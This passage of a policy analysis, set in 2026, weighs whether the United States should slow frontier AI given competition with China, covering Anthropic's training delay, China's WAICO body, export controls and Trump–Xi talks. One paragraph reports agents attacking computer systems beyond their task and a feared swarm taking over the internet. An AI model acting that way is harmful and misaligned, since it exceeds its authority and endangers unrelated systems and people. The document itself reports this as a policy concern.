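Amodei has long accepted that China would keep developing AI, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. In a 2025 interview, he said China had shown little interest in American safety initiatives and thought only a convincing danger to civilization would change that, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*.

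The usual objection is that China is following rather than racing. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a "fast follow" strategy in which Beijing accepts that its models will lag by a year or two for about ten years, copies what it can, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If that is right, slower progress at the American frontier would also give Chinese laboratories less to copy.

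But Chinese laboratories can keep improving their models whatever Beijing's strategy is. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank" in September 2026, when Americans were debating a slowdown. Beijing also suspects that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Amodei gives it some grounds for suspicion, since he wants both to slow frontier development and to tighten chip controls on China. The premise that China would not slow down is probably true if Washington slows down alone. It is much less certain if the two governments negotiate a slowdown, because they have not tried to.

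Whether China would catch up depends on how much the United States slows down. Alexander estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times China's compute, worth a lead of one to two years, and concluded that safety rules cost too little to matter. A rough formula shows why. If each equal percentage increase in compute buys the same amount of time, a rule that raises the cost of training by a fraction *c* shortens a lead *L* by

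*L* × log(1 + *c*) ÷ log(10)

A rule that adds 5 percent to costs would shorten a lead of one to two years by one to two weeks, and one that adds 25 percent would shorten it by five to ten weeks. The 25 percent rule would shorten a seven-month lead, the average gap between models, by about three weeks.

Stopping for two years, however, would use up any American lead that anyone has measured. Supporters of a slowdown answer that catching up is easier than passing. A follower can copy the leader, but pushing the frontier takes compute that China lacks. For this reason, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is.

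A leader that pauses may give up more than it used to, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that pace continues, a seven-month lead will be a larger gap in ability than it was in 2025.

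The United States could also lose its lead even if it doesn't slow down. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers in AI safety, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models' weights (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Someone who worries mainly about China might therefore accept a delay if a company used it to improve security.

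The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly is the hardest to test, since both harms are hypothetical. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead because leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei describes a more concrete military worry in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He compares very powerful AI to a country of 10 million Nobel Prize winners, which could control drone swarms and analyze intelligence.

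*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and does not make a country dangerous to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI. One reply is that Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so the worry does not rest on China's domestic politics alone.

A second objection is that an AI nobody controls would harm every country, including the one that built it. Amodei takes this risk seriously too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

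Some people who want a pause accept part of the premise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He and Amodei agree that losing to China would be very bad, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how long it would take to make it safe. The China argument is a strong one against an indefinite American halt, but it does not rule out a delay shorter than the US lead.

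### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial training stage, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did not attribute the delay to an incident and said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

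In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but kept doing research.

Waiting periods do more. During a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to make its next models more capable, which slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates, with wide uncertainty, for waiting periods that apply throughout the period of rapid progress:

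| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If American companies adopted the longer period and Chinese companies did not, the American companies would give up half to 70 percent of a seven-month lead. In return, testers could examine each model before it helped build its successor, and defenders could repair the software flaws the model found. This is a reasonable use of a lead of several months, but the lead is long enough to do it only about once.

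Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His 2025 plan was to hold a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of it to work on safeguards. But on Epoch AI's index, the American lead has never exceeded 14 months. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to widen its lead, give it up, or persuade China to slow down too. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far more than two, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

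The delay hurts Anthropic's position against its American competitors more than it hurts the United States' position against China. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It later released the model even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. Much of the pressure to go fast would therefore remain without China.

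In a July 2026 letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI laboratories asked for the means to pace AI development, writing that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

There are also reasons to doubt how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Still, the company probably did postpone something, because a false prospectus carries legal penalties.

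A better example of using up a lead may be Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably used "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

### What people want a lead for

Trump treats the AI lead itself as the goal. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September, and predicted that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If he is right, giving up any of the lead is a mistake, but no one has yet gained a permanent advantage.

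Others want a lead so that they can use it to take more safety precautions, as the leader does in the two-team race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits that democratic governments and their companies agree on, and then coordination with China while export controls stay in place. He supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

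In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the lead, to buy time and strengthen Washington's negotiating position. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Once research passed that point, but not before, the government would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The group is not sure that this kind of pacing would do more good than harm, and worries that badly designed rules would hold back careful laboratories and countries more than careless ones.

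The objection to this position is that a company or government that promises to use its lead for safety may never do so, because there is always a reason to keep the lead a little longer. Anthropic's six weeks are some evidence that a company will give up a little of its lead, but Amodei does not expect companies to do enough without a law.

Supporters of a negotiated halt do not base their case on the size of the US lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research while leaving today's AI in use. Verification is central to the proposal because the two governments do not trust each other.

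The AI Futures Project has a similar plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. The AI Futures Project replies that Washington could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. This reply addresses doubts about enforcement at home, but not how to find a hidden data center in China.

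In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how fast AI changes the world will depend more on people and organizations than on what models can do. They expect models to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

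Narayanan and Kapoor had made a stronger version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expected AI's large economic effects to take decades and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. On this view, a few months' lead in models matters little for national power, which agrees with Ding's account of earlier industrial revolutions. Slowing frontier development would then do the country little harm but also give it little protection, and the government would do better to help hospitals, schools and software companies adapt. The argument is weakest on cyberattacks, because a new AI ability can do damage long before institutions have adjusted.

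### Trump's statements, September to November 2026

Trump has become more willing to admit that AI carries risks, but he still makes American leadership over China a condition for any AI rule. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

Fifteen days later he signed the SI accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. They also accepted that it "may make sense" to eventually make these steps law. Nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Axios summed up the day's terms as press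 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Taken literally, that condition would allow fairly strict rules, because the United States is ahead. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg.

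### What the public wants

Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. The figures match those in a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, in which only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both, but Gallup did not ask them to choose between keeping the rules and staying ahead of China. Wiblin also cites a poll in which 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

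An experiment could measure how much the China argument sways people by asking one group about regulation with China mentioned in the question and another group without it. In the closest well-known study, which was about military AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and gave some of them different short texts about a US–China arms race. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more strongly with cooperating than with investing. Every question mentioned China, so the study cannot isolate the effect of naming it.

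Surveys suggest that public support for AI rules extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States, and the weakest in South Africa and India. Political ideology made no difference to support, and people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want rules. Chinese respondents may be cautious about disagreeing with official policy, and Beijing does not have to follow public opinion, so the Chinese result is weak evidence that China would slow down.

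*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses, as the researchers had expected. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that people who consider AI dangerous want their own armed forces to have it, but the survey cannot confirm that.

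Public opinion has not yet produced a federal safety law. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because the issue divides the parties less than most. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Wiblin considers that hard and suggests starting with measures that both parties already support, including stronger export controls on China.

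## China's account, its own bloc and the talks

Much of the American argument about slowing AI development depends on what China would do. The Chinese government has been publishing its own position on AI since 2023. It says the United States wants a monopoly and builds exclusive blocs to protect it, while China wants to share AI through international bodies that any country can join.

### Beijing's complaint

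Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The Chinese government uses the initiative to object to "technological monopolies" and to "forming exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. It also says that every country has an equal right to the technology, wants AI to stay under human control, and supports UN talks on a body to govern it.

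For a while the two governments cooperated on non-binding resolutions at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on building AI capacity in poorer countries.

In July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The same day, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points include energy, standards, open-source software and training for developing countries. Beijing must have prepared both before it saw the American plan, so they were hardly a reply to it.

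The message has changed little since. In October 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington said that "AI should not be owned by major countries", according to ABC News.

China's monopoly charge is stronger than American officials usually admit. Washington's chip sales to the Gulf don't refute it, because a monopolist wants customers too, and David Sacks's goal of a world that "runs on the American technology stack" is close to what Beijing describes. The June order on Anthropic's models and the draft letter on Pax Silica also support China's case. But several American companies compete fiercely with each other, and the White House encourages open-weight models, which are very hard to monopolize.

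Americans who distrust Beijing's diplomacy worry that it would spread Chinese AI rules to other countries. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) cites a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. If other countries copied such rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to pay to adapt theirs. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to join the international forums and compete there, though they grant that China's engagement may be more performance than substance. The danger they describe depends on countries writing Chinese standards into their laws or purchasing rules.

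### WAICO's members and powers

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Russian outlet 360.ru named the first signatories, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed two weeks later.

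| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
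| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37, and China's foreign ministry counted 38 by November. No G7 or EU member is on the list, and neither is India or Singapore.

Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are members of WAICO and are also among the five countries for which BIS tightened chip licensing in November. WAICO probably had nothing to do with the change, because BIS cited the risk of diversion and the other two countries, Singapore and Thailand, are not members. Chinese diplomats can still mention the overlap when they recruit.

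*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. Its main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. The Russian site Klerk.ru adds that it will help members align their national strategies and run joint research and teaching projects. Zakon.kz, a Kazakh legal news site, summarizes a draft that applied the shared approach only to civilian AI, which would leave military AI to other talks.

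None of these accounts mentions WAICO having the power to inspect, license or punish. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that members were still settling its leadership and governance in August. China became the first country to ratify the agreement on 6 November, and three days later foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the focus would be practical help for developing countries (Xinhua). Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November.

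Chinese economic policy gives a clearer idea of what that help might include. On 17 July, China's planning agency published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation. The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If Trivium is right, a body that China presents as belonging to everyone will start with an agenda written in Beijing. China also proposed and hosts the organization, so it will need to show other members that they can change that agenda.

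### Why the two groups barely overlap

WAICO deals with rules and skills, and Pax Silica with the materials, factories and ports behind AI. Kazakhstan could adopt a WAICO standard for testing a hospital's diagnostic software and also sell minerals to a chip maker in a Pax Silica country without breaking a promise to either group. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Özdemir (2026) writes that the two groups recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain" and expects states not to choose between them.

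WAICO has a treaty that governments ratify, but it seems to impose few obligations on them, and China has not publicly told members to stay out of American groups. Pax Silica has only a two-page declaration of intentions, but the State Department has since demanded loyalty from its members.

The conflict is more real with two other American schemes. Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement promise to favor growth over strict regulation, which could clash with whatever rules WAICO's members agree on. The American AI Exports Program sells whole packages of technology, which are harder to sell in a country whose technical standards suit Chinese models better. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also links the two Chinese efforts, describing the quality of the latest models as backing for Beijing's wish to set the rules.

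### How open China is

The best evidence for China's claim to openness is that anyone can download its leading models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's, for free. Releasing the weights also serves the companies' own interests, because other firms can then run the models for users whom a laboratory short of chips could not serve from its own data centers. Users in other countries benefit even if that is the motive.

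Beijing has been much less generous with minerals. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which chip makers use. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium and two other minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

In October 2025 China went further with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chip production. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing suspended the rule within weeks as part of the truce. The rule was nearly a copy of the American foreign direct product rule, the kind of unilateral coercion that China condemned in its 2023 initiative.

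Then, on 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different ways of supplying AI abroad:

| Way of supplying AI abroad | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
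| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Other open-source exports | Simplified licensing |
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Within the controls |

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* in ChinaTalk (2026).

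The exemption covers open-source models that China has already released, since a licence rule could not recall them. New open-source releases would still need a licence, though through a "simplified" process, so Beijing could gain a say over a future Kimi release, even if it has no need to use that power today. The draft also favors the kind of use that leaves foreign customers most dependent on Chinese companies. A foreign government ministry could keep using a restricted model through a Chinese company's app, which the company can switch off, but the company would need permission to install the model in the ministry's own data center.

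China's openness is real, and its free models are useful. But both governments restrict exports where they control a key part of the supply, and China can withhold metals just as the United States withholds chips.

### The charge of copying

American officials say that some of what China gives away came from American laboratories. Distillation originally meant training a small model to imitate a larger one, and companies routinely do this with their own models. In the disputed form, a laboratory sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which it can do without the competitor's weights.

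Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic in February 2026, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

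| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and information from industry partners. It also described questions designed to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

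Beijing rejects the accusations and says the United States is pursuing an AI monopoly, according to ABC News. DeepSeek gave a narrower denial in 2025, telling reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages in its training data contained many of them.

Anthropic's evidence is specific, but Anthropic is a competitor, and outsiders cannot check its private logs. Even if the evidence is accurate, distillation explains only part of China's progress. Sixteen million exchanges, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. A laboratory has to build a capable model before it can use copied answers to improve particular skills. That later training still matters, as DeepSeek showed in 2025 when it used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model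 to teach much smaller models to reason far better.

The word "steal" is harder to defend than the factual claims behind it. American companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking, and Trump has defended that. A Chinese company could argue that training on a chatbot's answers is no different. That argument is weaker if Anthropic is right about the fake accounts, because the companies would then have lied to get access they knew Anthropic had refused them.

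### Three meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they discussed AI each time.

Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI during the Beijing visit of 13–15 May and that their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. American and Chinese officials had held only one such dialogue before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Reuters reported in July that talks were planned for September, which would be the first under Trump.

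Each side has presented the talks as a sign of the other's weakness. Bessent attributed them to the American lead in AI, while Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

In Washington on 24 September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Guo was still using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in November.

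An incident channel could matter a great deal if, for example, a runaway swarm of agents like the one Amodei described hit a Chinese power company, because officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack. A channel helps only if both sides know who answers, what counts as an incident, and whether a government will admit a mistake by one of its companies.

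The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is the least clear. The Chinese government reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan to draw up steps toward a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the talks. Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this.

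| Meeting | Announced | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation on AI | Chinese account of the talks |
| Shenzhen, November | People always involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

Xi's remark in September makes Bessent's report plausible, but the promise is weaker than an earlier one. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. That commitment covered a single decision, whereas "involved in military decisions" could mean anything from an officer choosing every target to an officer having ten seconds to approve a list of fifty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete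 scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and wants governments to develop them "before paying a terrible price".

### What the Cold War comparison can bear

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over nuclear risk for decades while each tried to get ahead. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, which is the closest precedent for the AI channel. In 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. Rivals can evidently reach agreements on some risks while still competing, though they may shift the competition to whatever the agreements omit.

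The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline when the United States had far more long-range missiles, and it weakened neither side. The freeze had to wait until the Soviet Union had caught up, and by 1972 the Soviets had 1,618 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. This suggests that an incident channel between Washington and Beijing could work now. A cap on the size of training runs would be much harder to agree on, because China would be accepting second place and the United States would be giving up the chance to widen its lead.

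The comparison with nuclear arms control fails most clearly on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, and under a 1987 treaty inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Large data centers are visible, and outside researchers already estimate their capacity, but photographs do not show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a more discouraging precedent, since it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. As with AI, the same biology laboratory can do both harmless and dangerous work.

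The superpowers also owned the weapons they negotiated about, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models, so Washington may learn of an accident after the company does. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, neither government controls who runs it, so a limit that only two countries accept would not cover many users.

Trade gives the US and China more to exchange than Moscow and Washington ever had, since either government can offer chips or minerals in return for restraint. But a dispute over chips can also end talks about safety. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions".

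The form of any deal is another weak point. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defenses by 88 votes to 2, which helped it last 30 years. The AI understandings depend on the good relationship between Trump and Xi, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
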